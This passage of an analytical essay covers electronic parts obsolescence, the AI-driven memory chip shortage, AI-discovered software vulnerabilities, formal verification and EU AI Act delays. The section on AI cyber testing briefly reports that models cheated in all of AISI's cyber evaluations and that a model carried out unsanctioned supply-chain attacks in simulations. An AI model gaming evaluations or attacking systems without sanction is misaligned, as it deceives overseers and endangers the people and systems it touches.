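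The consultancy McKinsey calls this the "two speed" challenge. Manufacturers have to support such products for 30 years or more, but some of their parts have life cycles of less than five years. The American B-52 bomber is an extreme case, since the Air Force is expected to fly it for more than 94 years, according to the textbook chapter *Product Sectors Affected by Obsolescence Problems*.

Companies such as Motorola once built chips especially for the military, but they left that market because it was too small, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Problem of Outdated Avionics*. From the early 1990s the Pentagon turned to commercial parts, which were cheaper because factories made them in huge numbers for other customers. Its supply then depended on what those customers kept buying. The National Academies' *Aging Avionics in Military Aircraft* (2001) predicted that the F-22 fighter's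 electronics would go through four updates before the first production aircraft was finished. It also estimated that dealing with discontinued parts would cost close to $1 billion each for the F-15, the F-22 and the U-2, without adding any new capability.

Peter Sandborn, an engineer who studies obsolescence, defines an obsolete system as one whose design must change just to keep it in use, according to *Sandborn writes about obsolete systems for IEEE Spectrum*, from the University of Maryland's Institute for Systems Research. Civilian systems can become obsolete in this sense too. Gizmodo recalls a breakdown on the New York subway, where the signalling system dated from 1904 and only two companies in the world could repair it, one in Pittsburgh and one in Paris.

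### What it costs when a part disappears

A chipmaker usually announces months ahead that it will stop making a part, and sets a date for last orders. Customers can look for a substitute, buy enough to last, or change their design. Mandelbaum and Patterson (2022), in *New DMSMS Resolutions*, give average costs for the Pentagon, whose abbreviation DMSMS covers the loss of manufacturers and materials. In 2022 dollars, they include:

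| Remedy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Use another part already approved for the design | $1,179 |
| Buy a lifetime's supply | $5,999 |
| Use a simple substitute | $14,418 |
| Pay for longer production or support | $29,197 |
| Repair or salvage old parts | $74,524 |
| Set up a new source from existing designs | $301,967 |
| Redesign the assembly around the part | $1,252,706 |
| Redevelop the part without existing designs | $1,915,676 |
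| Redesign or replace a complex system | $11,792,758 |

The figures for a new source and for redeveloping a part are preliminary, because Mandelbaum and Patterson had little data for them and relied partly on engineering judgement. The estimated cost of redeveloping one part is, oddly, higher than that of redesigning the whole assembly it belongs to, and they noticed a similar oddity in the older data.

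Most discontinued parts cause little trouble. The Pentagon's Defense Standardization Program Office (2015) analysed 4,562 cases that 28 organisations had reported to the Commerce Department. In two thirds of them, engineers found another approved part or a simple substitute. Buying a lifetime supply solved another 15%. Only about 7% required a redesign or a new item or source, but these made up about 95% of the total cost, which comes to roughly $726 million if we multiply the number of cases by the average costs. An owner can therefore spend little on discontinued parts for years and then face one that costs more than all the others together.

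One way to redevelop a part is emulation, in which engineers design a new chip that responds to every signal as the old one did, so the rest of the equipment can stay the same. The new chip still has to be tested and manufactured, and the factory that makes it may later close.

Governments can also pay for a factory of their own or for guaranteed access to someone else's. From 2004 the Pentagon paid IBM to make sensitive chips in a secure American factory. In 2015 IBM handed its chip business to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by a state fund in Abu Dhabi. The Pentagon kept its access but did not choose the new supplier. The Pentagon also has a small factory in California that makes old designs in small numbers. Such a factory can keep making chips that commercial manufacturers have dropped, but it still depends on the machines and wafers that suppliers choose to sell.

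Having several suppliers may also help. Foster, MacIntyre and Quade studied 1,821 records of US Navy parts in *Predicting Obsolescence Patterns in DMSMS for Critical Systems* (2025) and found that parts bought through open competition were less likely to become obsolete. This doesn't prove that competition kept them in production, because parts that many companies want to make are probably in high demand.

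### How a lifetime purchase runs out

Suppose a company makes waterworks controllers that each contain one memory chip, and the chipmaker announces that it will stop making the chip. The company has 10,000 controllers in service. It plans to sell 1,000 more a year for five years and has promised to support all of them for the next 15 years. It expects 2% of the chips to fail each year and assumes that no customer will retire a controller.

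The new controllers need 5,000 chips. For repairs, the company allows one chip a year for every 50 controllers in service, which comes to 4,250 chips over 212,500 controller-years. It needs 9,250 in all and buys 10,000 to be safe. At $3.20 each, they cost $32,000. Dry, temperature-controlled storage at $2,000 a year adds $30,000 over the 15 years. With another $6,000 for paperwork, the total is $68,000, far less than the cost of a redesign.

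The plan depends on two forecasts, and a modest error in either one uses up the stock:

| | As planned | 3% fail each year | 1,500 sold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for new controllers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| Chips for repairs | 4,250 | 6,375 | 4,875 |
| Total needed | 9,250 | 11,375 | 12,375 |
| Shortfall | none | 1,375 | 2,375 |
| Stock runs out | after year 15 | late in year 12 | early in year 9 |

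If the controller sells better than expected, the company will run out of chips early, just as it would if some were defective. It could protect itself by buying 20,000 chips for another $32,000. But the controller contains many other parts, which may be discontinued at different times, and if losing one of them forces a redesign, the stored memory chips may become useless.

*DDR5 prices drop nearly 30%, but memory costs are still far from normal* (Kundu, 2026) reports that a common type of memory chip cost $3.20 in early 2025 and $74.10 about a year later. A company that bought 10,000 chips at the first price and needed another 1,375 at the second would have paid about $102,000 for the extra chips, more than three times the cost of its original stock. The Pentagon's average for a lifetime purchase leaves out the price of the parts, so it would not have shown this risk.

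### From AI data centres to old memory

The chip is a kind of DRAM, the memory that holds whatever a computer is working on. Manufacturers sell DRAM in generations. DDR2 dates from 2003, DDR4 from 2014, and new computers mostly use DDR5. A circuit board designed for one generation does not work with another, so a DDR4 machine can use only DDR4. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM.

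AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of DRAM chips stacked to move data faster. In the second quarter of 2025, a leading version sold for more than four times the price of DDR5, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). Since the two share production capacity, manufacturers had good reason to cut production of ordinary memory. TrendForce expected DDR5 to become the more profitable product in early 2026, which would encourage manufacturers to shift some capacity back. But its forecast was for server DDR5, so the shift would not help anyone with a ten-year-old controller.

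DDR4 was already nearing the end of its commercial life. In June 2025 Micron told customers that it would stop shipping DDR4 for PCs and data centres within two or three quarters, though it would keep supplying some long-standing customers in the car, industrial and networking businesses. Then demand from AI grew faster than manufacturers could expand, and DDR4 became scarce. Owners who had stayed with DDR4 were now paying more for it than the newer, faster DDR5 cost. By late October 2025 the difference was 87% on the spot market, where buyers pay for immediate delivery, according to PC Gamer's *DDR4 RAM prices continue to surge ahead of DDR5* (2025).

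Contract prices, which large buyers agree with manufacturers in advance, rose too. TrendForce at first expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 8 to 13% in the last quarter of 2025. It raised this to 18 to 23% in October, and by January it put the increase at 45 to 50%, as Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reports. TrendForce forecast a further 55 to 60% for the first quarter of 2026, but Kundu gives the actual rise as 95%, with another 58 to 63% expected in the second quarter. Together these increases would more than quadruple the price in nine months. Since specialists could not forecast memory prices three months ahead, a maker of waterworks controllers had little chance of forecasting them for 15 years.

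Nearly all of the increase in DRAM revenue came from higher prices. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% higher. The average price was therefore about four and a half times as high as a year earlier.

### Why older memory was no refuge

Buyers who could not afford new memory turned to older types. SoylentNews (2026), in a repost from The Register, describes manufacturers replacing DDR4 with DDR3 in some products and redesigning some DDR3 products to use DDR2. Customers who had used DDR2 all along now had to compete with these manufacturers for it.

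The supply of DDR2 was also falling. Winbond, a Taiwanese company and one of the main suppliers, was moving capacity to DDR3 and DDR4, where it could now earn more. Another Taiwanese supplier, ESMT, planned to make as much DDR2 as its share of a contract factory allowed. TrendForce expected DDR2 contract prices to rise 55 to 60% in the second quarter of 2026 and 35 to 40% in the third, which would more than double them in six months. James (2026) points out in *2003-era DDR2 memory prices jump up to 60%* that DDR2 was the oldest type still in production, so its users had no older type to switch to.

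The large manufacturers continued to withdraw from DDR4. In May, *Samsung Is Ending LPDDR4 RAM Production* (Greenbaum, 2026) reported that Samsung was dropping the version used in cheaper phones. In July, Gizchina's *DDR4 Prices Are Jumping 50% This Quarter* (2026) described all three big companies as leaving DDR4. Analysts had expected the price of a common DDR4 part to rise by 10 to 20% that quarter, but it was on course to rise by more than 50%. By October, the market for DRAM in televisions, networking equipment and similar goods relied heavily on Taiwanese manufacturers, according to UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* (2026).

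Buyers without long-term contracts faced the highest prices. The contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip reached a record $27.50 in October 2026, according to TechRadar. The spot price of a similar chip was about $46.80 in early November, or 70% more, according to GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам'ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання* (2026). A small manufacturer that needs a few hundred chips for repairs is more likely to pay the spot price.

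### Phones, cars and scanners

How much a memory shortage affects a product depends partly on memory's share of the product's price. If a $150 phone contains $20 of memory and the price of memory rises to four and a half times its earlier level, the phone costs $70 more to make. For a $1 million hospital scanner that contains $100 of memory, the same rise adds $350, a negligible share of its price.

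As expected, the shortage has hurt the phone and PC markets. In February 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that phone shipments would fall 8.4% that year, PC shipments would fall 10.4%, and PC prices would rise 17%, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026). Gartner also expected businesses to keep their PCs 15% longer and consumers 20% longer.

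The manufacturer can afford to outbid almost anyone for the scanner's $100 of memory, as long as somebody still makes the right kind. Expensive equipment with few chips is therefore fairly safe from high prices, but not from discontinued parts. The manufacturer's small orders give a chipmaker little reason to keep a production line open, as the military found with Motorola. Han (2026), in *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices*, reports that the rising cost of older chips was affecting networking gear and industrial devices by July.

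Cars also contain little memory for their price, but carmakers need it in large quantities. Many carmakers cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, and chipmakers gave the capacity to electronics companies. In 2021, car factories stood idle because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. A carmaker can't quickly switch to another memory chip, because it has to test whether the replacement can withstand years of heat, cold and vibration.

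In late 2026, the danger for memory buyers was shifting from high prices to being unable to get chips. TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise only 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). But manufacturers were restricting shipments, and industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50% for the next two or three quarters, according to Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026).

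### Electricity

Data centres compete with everyone else for electricity too. PJM, which runs the power grid for all or part of 13 American states and Washington, DC, holds auctions in which power companies are paid to guarantee that enough capacity will be available. The price in most of the region rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion, or 174%, to the cost of the second auction. Retiring power stations and changes to the auction's rules also raised the price.

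Households, including those that have never used AI, pay much of this through their bills. Their bills rose by a far smaller percentage than the auction price, since capacity is only one part of the cost of electricity. Electricity is hard to store for years, so a hospital cannot make a lifetime purchase of it as it can with memory chips. A zone can generate its own electricity, as Amish workshops do with diesel engines, although it may then have to buy fuel. Regulators can also make data centres pay more of the cost, which is easier than telling a chipmaker in another country what to produce.

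### Will high prices bring back supply?

High prices usually encourage companies to produce more, and memory manufacturers are building. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.1 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, about 80% of its revenue, so it has every reason to expand. But the main projects will take years:

| Company | Site | Expected | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Cheongju, South Korea | End of 2027 | Packaging and testing of high-bandwidth memory |
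| Micron | Virginia, United States | 2027 and 2028 | New DRAM capacity |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, South Korea | By 2028 | DRAM |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan | 2028 | High-bandwidth memory |

Tom's Hardware reports that nearly all new investment is going into high-bandwidth memory. Micron's Virginia site is the most promising for long-lived equipment, because the company has used it to make memory for carmakers, industrial firms and the military. The other plants could help indirectly by making DDR5 cheap again. Manufacturers who switched to older types would then switch back, leaving more of the older memory for people who cannot use DDR5.

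Some relief has come sooner. At a trade show in June 2026, more than half a dozen companies told reporters that they were returning to DDR4 memory modules or to circuit boards that use them (Sims, 2026, *The RAM crisis is resurrecting DDR4 memory and motherboard production*). AMD restarted production of a four-year-old processor that works with DDR4. This helps people with old PCs, who can buy new boards and processors again. It does less for the supply of memory, because most companies that assemble modules buy the chips from someone else.

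SK Hynix expects the shortage to outlast these projects. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told Reuters in July that 2027 would be the industry's worst year ever for supply and that demand would exceed the company's capacity even beyond 2030 (CNA, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027*, 2026). In October the company warned that the shortage could persist through 2030, and it had already committed more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028 under long-term agreements (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026).

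Memory sellers benefit when customers believe this, because those customers sign long contracts at high prices. Investors seem less convinced. Even after a rally, the company's shares were down just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because people feared that spending on AI would slow. The cloud companies' budgets also look hard to sustain. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will take 47% of the largest cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, which would leave less than a third in 2027 for processors, buildings and everything else.

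By the end of November, the shortage showed signs of easing. The spot price of the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip had fallen about 7% in three weeks, GSMinfo reports, and TrendForce expected manufacturers to make considerably more consumer DRAM in 2027 than in 2026, though still less than in 2024. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the cuts that Han's sources predicted, unless production recovers late in the year or smaller companies provide most of the increase.

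If demand from AI collapsed, prices could fall within months, as they have after earlier memory booms, but discontinued types of memory might not return. A manufacturer that has converted its DDR2 line has little reason to convert it back once its customers have redesigned their products to work without DDR2. The owner of a machine that still needs DDR2 would then face the redesign that a lifetime purchase was supposed to avoid, even though the shortage was over.

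## Old software and AI that finds its flaws

Software doesn't fail or go out of production as memory chips do. A waterworks controller that has run the same program since 2008 will respond to the same signals in the same way for as long as its hardware lasts, but the program can become less safe as other people learn more about it.

Nearly every large program contains mistakes. Some are vulnerabilities, which let an outsider do something the owner would forbid, such as read patients' records or stop a pump. Suppose the controller left the factory with 40 vulnerabilities that nobody had noticed. If nobody has changed the program, it still has those 40, but the waterworks is in more danger if attackers knew of none in 2008 and know of ten now. A program that always gives the same result for the same input can still become less secure, because someone may discover an input that gives a harmful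 result.

Leaving software alone avoids the new mistakes that programmers often add along with new features. Obscure old programs also used to be fairly safe because searching them for flaws was rarely worth the trouble. For example, 200 small clinics might use the same old billing program. A specialist might spend three months and $50,000 finding a way in and could expect to extort only $20,000, so the attack would lose money. If an AI model can do the search for $500, the attack becomes profitable, even though the clinics have changed nothing.

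Fixes to newer versions of software can also endanger older ones. When developers publish a fix, anyone can compare the new code with the old and work out what was wrong. Owners who don't install the fix, or whose version no longer gets fixes, are then less safe than before.

### Flaws that survived for decades

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an outsider crash a machine. Another flaw had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, even though automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times. Developers had fixed both flaws before the announcement.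 Experts had examined these well-known programs for years, so programs that few people have ever examined probably have many more undiscovered flaws.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave early access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was to let them fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 vulnerabilities in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved one of those ratings.

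In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. The disagreement may arise partly because the model had two versions. The research group Epoch AI explains that some early tests used a version about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas Glasswing's partners received a much stronger one. If Schneier is right, owners of old software have more to worry about, because attackers could find the same flaws with other models.

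Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. By late May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported. It was still early, and Anthropic had probably missed some fixes, but several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. By 2 November, Anthropic's public count showed 5,087 reported flaws of all severity levels in 680 open-source projects, of which maintainers had fixed 629. The share of real flaws fixed may be higher, since 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check and may include false alarms. CIS's *Security Stagflation* reports that the backlog has forced some flaw-reporting programmes to close, including one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

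### A 32-step attack

Breaking into an organisation takes more than finding one flaw. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who is already inside must complete 32 steps to take over the network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and 22 steps on average.

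A newer version finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

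In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models finished it six and seven times. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the model's weights, or trained parameters, so others can run it on their own computers.

The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. In July AISI also reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so the exact scores should be treated with some caution. A bank with a security team is much better protected than the simulated company, but a small clinic or waterworks with old, unmonitored machines may not be.

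### A few months' warning

Restricting access to the most capable models gives defenders time only until an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, becomes as capable. Users can remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot monitor them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the leading open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

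The shorter lag comes from tests of separate skills, and the longer one from simulated networks. AISI warned that it could not predict whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview as quickly. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but only once. It also never took full control of the target program in 41 tests of attack-writing, while the best models took full control in about 20.

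A lag of a few months matters a great deal to equipment that gets one update a year. Suppose a hospital updates a scanner every January, and developers publish fixes evenly through the year for flaws that the best models find. Criminals can find the same flaws L months later, when open-weight models catch up. The hospital is exposed if its next update is more than L months away, which is true for a fraction (12 − L)/12 of the flaws. If we count the others as zero, the average exposure is (12 − L)²/24 months per flaw:

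| Lag of open-weight models | Flaws that criminals can find before the update | Average exposure per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 17% | 0.2 months |
| 7 months | 42% | 1.0 months |
| 6 months | 50% | 1.5 months |
| 4 months | 67% | 2.7 months |

AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, so the average exposure rises from 0.2–1.5 months to 1.0–2.7. In this example, a scanner updated monthly would have no exposure, while one that is never updated would stay exposed to every flaw. Actual exposure is worse, because some criminals will misuse closed models or learn about flaws from the published fixes.

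Few organisations install fixes quickly. CyberScoop describes a study by the telecoms company Verizon of more than 13,000 organisations in 2025, in which the median time to fully fix a vulnerability was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities on a US government list of flaws that attackers already use, down from 38%.

These figures cover all sectors, and hospitals are probably slower. ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, says health care technology can take more than a year to patch at scale, though this is a general statement and not a measurement. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) explains why factories and utilities are slow too. Operators may wait a long time for a chance to stop the equipment, suppliers have to approve the changes, and a site may have machines from many makers.

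Sometimes no fix comes at all. *Evaluating the Future Device Security Risk Indicator for Hundreds of IoT Devices* (2022) looked at products from Axis, a maker of network cameras, and found 423 models that the company had never patched and 370 that had received between 2 and 19 patches. Some of the 423 may not have needed a patch. The longest wait for a fix was about 16.5 years. Google's Pixel phones get regular updates, but even there *Aftershock* (2026) found that fixes to Linux, on which Android runs, took a median of 181 days to reach the phones.

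Attackers often move faster than hospitals patch. Weiss (2026), in *Healthcare's 30-day patch policy may already be obsolete*, cites a median of five days in 2025 between the publication of a serious vulnerability and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. The median covers only vulnerabilities that attackers went on to use, but many hospital policies allow 30 days to patch any vulnerability, including those. In June 2026 the US government set patching deadlines as short as three days for the most dangerous vulnerabilities, according to the consultancy Clearwater, but these apply only to federal civilian agencies.

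### Disconnecting the machine

An owner who cannot update a machine can disconnect it from every network. A distant attacker then has no direct way to reach it, even if he knows its flaws. This barely affects a lathe that works alone, but a hospital scanner is much less useful if it can't send images to doctors. A common compromise in industry is to divide a site into separate zones and control the links between them.

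Malicious software can reach a machine that has no internet connection when an engineer plugs in a laptop to service it, a supplier delivers a replacement part with software already on it, or an employee copies a file from a memory stick. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. Supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or services they trust, may become more common. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

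Allen Hoover's computer for Amish businesses is offline, which protects it from most attacks. But it uses Linux and LibreOffice, and Anthropic has published flaws in both. Several of the LibreOffice flaws affect how it opens files. If a business never updates the computer, any of these flaws in its version will remain, and a customer's file could exploit them.

Disconnection also makes it harder to install fixes and notice intrusions. A machine that has been offline for ten years may have ten years of known flaws, so even one careless connection is dangerous. Disconnection works best for machines that few people service and that rarely need new files, because their owners can check everything that is loaded onto them.

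### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification comes closer to a guarantee than any other defence for old software. It is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas testers can try only some of those inputs. If the proof is valid and its assumptions hold, even a more capable AI model will not find an input that makes the program violate the specification.

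The best-known example is seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, most of them at the Australian research centre NICTA, completed the main proof in 2009. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do and a more detailed one that included its data structures and algorithms. They proved that the detailed version does only what the abstract one allows, and that the kernel's C code does only what the detailed version allows, so the code obeys the abstract specification. The proof also rules out several common flaws, such as writing data outside the memory reserved for it.

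The kernel had only about 8,700 lines of C. Klein and colleagues spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing it and about 20 on the proof, including nine on tools and methods that others could reuse. Testing had already found 16 mistakes in the code, and the proof found another 144. They estimated that proving a similar kernel correct would take about six person-years. At that rate, verifying the roughly 40 million lines of Linux would take more than 27,000 person-years, even if the work grew only in proportion to the code.

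The 2009 proof assumed the correctness of the hardware, the start-up code, about 600 lines of assembly code and the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. They also showed that the kernel, when properly configured, stops programs from reading or altering each other's data in ways the specification forbids.

But verified software still depends on assumptions about hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let a program infer another program's secrets from small differences in timing. The seL4 proofs did not cover timing, so they remained valid but did not rule out these attacks. A specification can also be wrong. If the specification for a drug pump allows a dose that is ten times too high, a pump verified against it can still deliver that dose.

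A verified kernel can still make unverified software safer by confining it. In a Pentagon research programme, security experts started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer but could not reach the flight controls, because the seL4 kernel isolated that part. The owner of an old program could confine it in a similar way. But moving it to a new kernel may require new hardware and new safety approval, much as a discontinued part can force a redesign. A slow zone might accept one such change if its software could then stay the same for decades.

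### AI that repairs software

Defenders can use AI too, and those with early access can use a better model than most attackers have. If a developer fixes every flaw the best model finds before releasing a program, a weaker open-weight model may find few others. Over time, this could make new software much safer than old software.

There is good evidence that AI can repair software. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, an American government competition that ended in August 2025, the teams' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* describes a further $1.4 million in prizes for using these systems on real software, including software used in hospitals. In 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found while testing Anthropic's Mythos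 Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

AI may also make proofs less work to write. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. AI models make mistakes, but a proof checker rejects faulty proofs, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time. People would still have to check that the specification describes what they want.

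The benefits go mainly to software that somebody maintains. Anthropic reports that businesses used another of its models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Firefox users usually get fixes automatically. A hospital has to wait for the equipment maker, though ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* describes a programme that aims to cut the time needed to secure vulnerable equipment from months to days. If the maker has gone out of business, there may be nobody to receive a report of the flaw or to write and test a fix.

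Shared components widen this gap. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software used by billions of devices, that would let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The developers fixed the flaw, but a device is protected only once its maker issues an update and its owner installs it. For devices that will never get the update, publishing the fix mainly helps attackers.

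A slow zone can reduce the danger by keeping a machine's behaviour the same while letting its code change. Hospital staff can use a scanner the same way for fifteen years if its maker keeps repairing the software. But the hospital then depends on the maker to keep up with attackers, which increasingly requires access to the latest AI models.

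## The European Union's rules on AI

The European Union (EU) is better placed to set terms than the owner of an old hospital scanner, who has to accept whatever chips and software other people make. It has 27 member states and about 450 million people, and few large companies want to stop selling to them. In 2024 it adopted the AI Act, which in most respects puts stricter conditions on AI than American law does. If competition can loosen the rules of a market this large, a smaller slow zone will find it even harder to protect itself by law.

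The EU is a slow zone only in a limited sense, since its leaders want more AI. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal from the European Commission, repeats the aim of making the EU "a global leader in AI". The EU's AI Act exempts AI built only for scientific research or for military use, so it doesn't require Europe to fall behind in weapons. It sets conditions that certain systems must meet before anyone sells or uses them in the EU, but it doesn't stop the technology itself from changing.

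### The timetable and the delay

The Act bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It treats other uses of AI as high-risk, including helping to decide who gets a job or a loan, and keeping products such as lifts and medical devices safe. Companies that make high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep detailed records, allow for human oversight and check that the system complies before they sell it. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots, have separate duties.

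The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules were to start applying in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed some of the dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin.

| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
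| Commission's power to fine their developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

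The delay is 16 months for hiring and lending, and 12 months for regulated products. Until the delay ends, a job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects can still use data protection and discrimination law, but the program's maker does not have to meet the Act's requirements.

Some systems will escape those requirements for much longer. If a company sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption was in the original Act, but the delay gives companies more time to qualify for it. The exemption also gives them a reason to leave an old design alone, which is risky for software that needs improving.

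A few rules became permanently looser. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. Most of the Act no longer applies to AI in machinery, which the EU's machinery rules now cover. Those rules must offer a similar level of protection by August 2028.

### Rules that stayed or became stricter

Developers of general-purpose models got no such delay. Since August 2025 they have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

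The amending law also extended the supervision of the Commission's AI Office to most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A developer of such a system now deals with one regulator instead of potentially 27, which saves it money but makes it harder to seek out a lenient one.

Parliament and the member states added the new bans, which the Commission had not proposed, after the spread of "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a company breaks the ban if it sells a system for this purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures from its system and it has not installed adequate safeguards. The Commission had proposed giving existing systems six extra months to meet the rules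 on marking AI-generated content, but the legislators allowed four.

No further postponement had followed by early December 2026. The Commission had wanted to tie the high-risk dates to the arrival of technical standards, with a final deadline, but the legislators chose fixed dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies not to count on another extension. That is sensible advice for a company, though the legislators could still move the dates again. The Commission is already reviewing the combined effect of its digital laws on competitiveness and may propose more changes. *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance* (Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec, 2026) reports that a companion proposal to amend the EU's data protection law was still under negotiation in the autumn.

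Some critics wanted more than a delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) says the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

### Why the EU moved the dates

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness that the European Commission had requested. He warned that Europe was falling behind in advanced technology, partly because of overlapping digital rules. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to amend the AI Act, cites Draghi on how accumulating rules have sometimes hurt competitiveness.

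Companies were asking for a delay too. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, claims that the association had led industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The American government also applied pressure. Vice-President JD Vance attacked heavy regulation of AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

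The amending law itself gives only two reasons for the new dates. The harmonised standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. The Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system be accurate, but it leaves the details of how to test accuracy to the standards. A company that follows such a standard can presume that it has met the matching part of the Act. Without one, it has to work out what the Act requires and may guess wrong.

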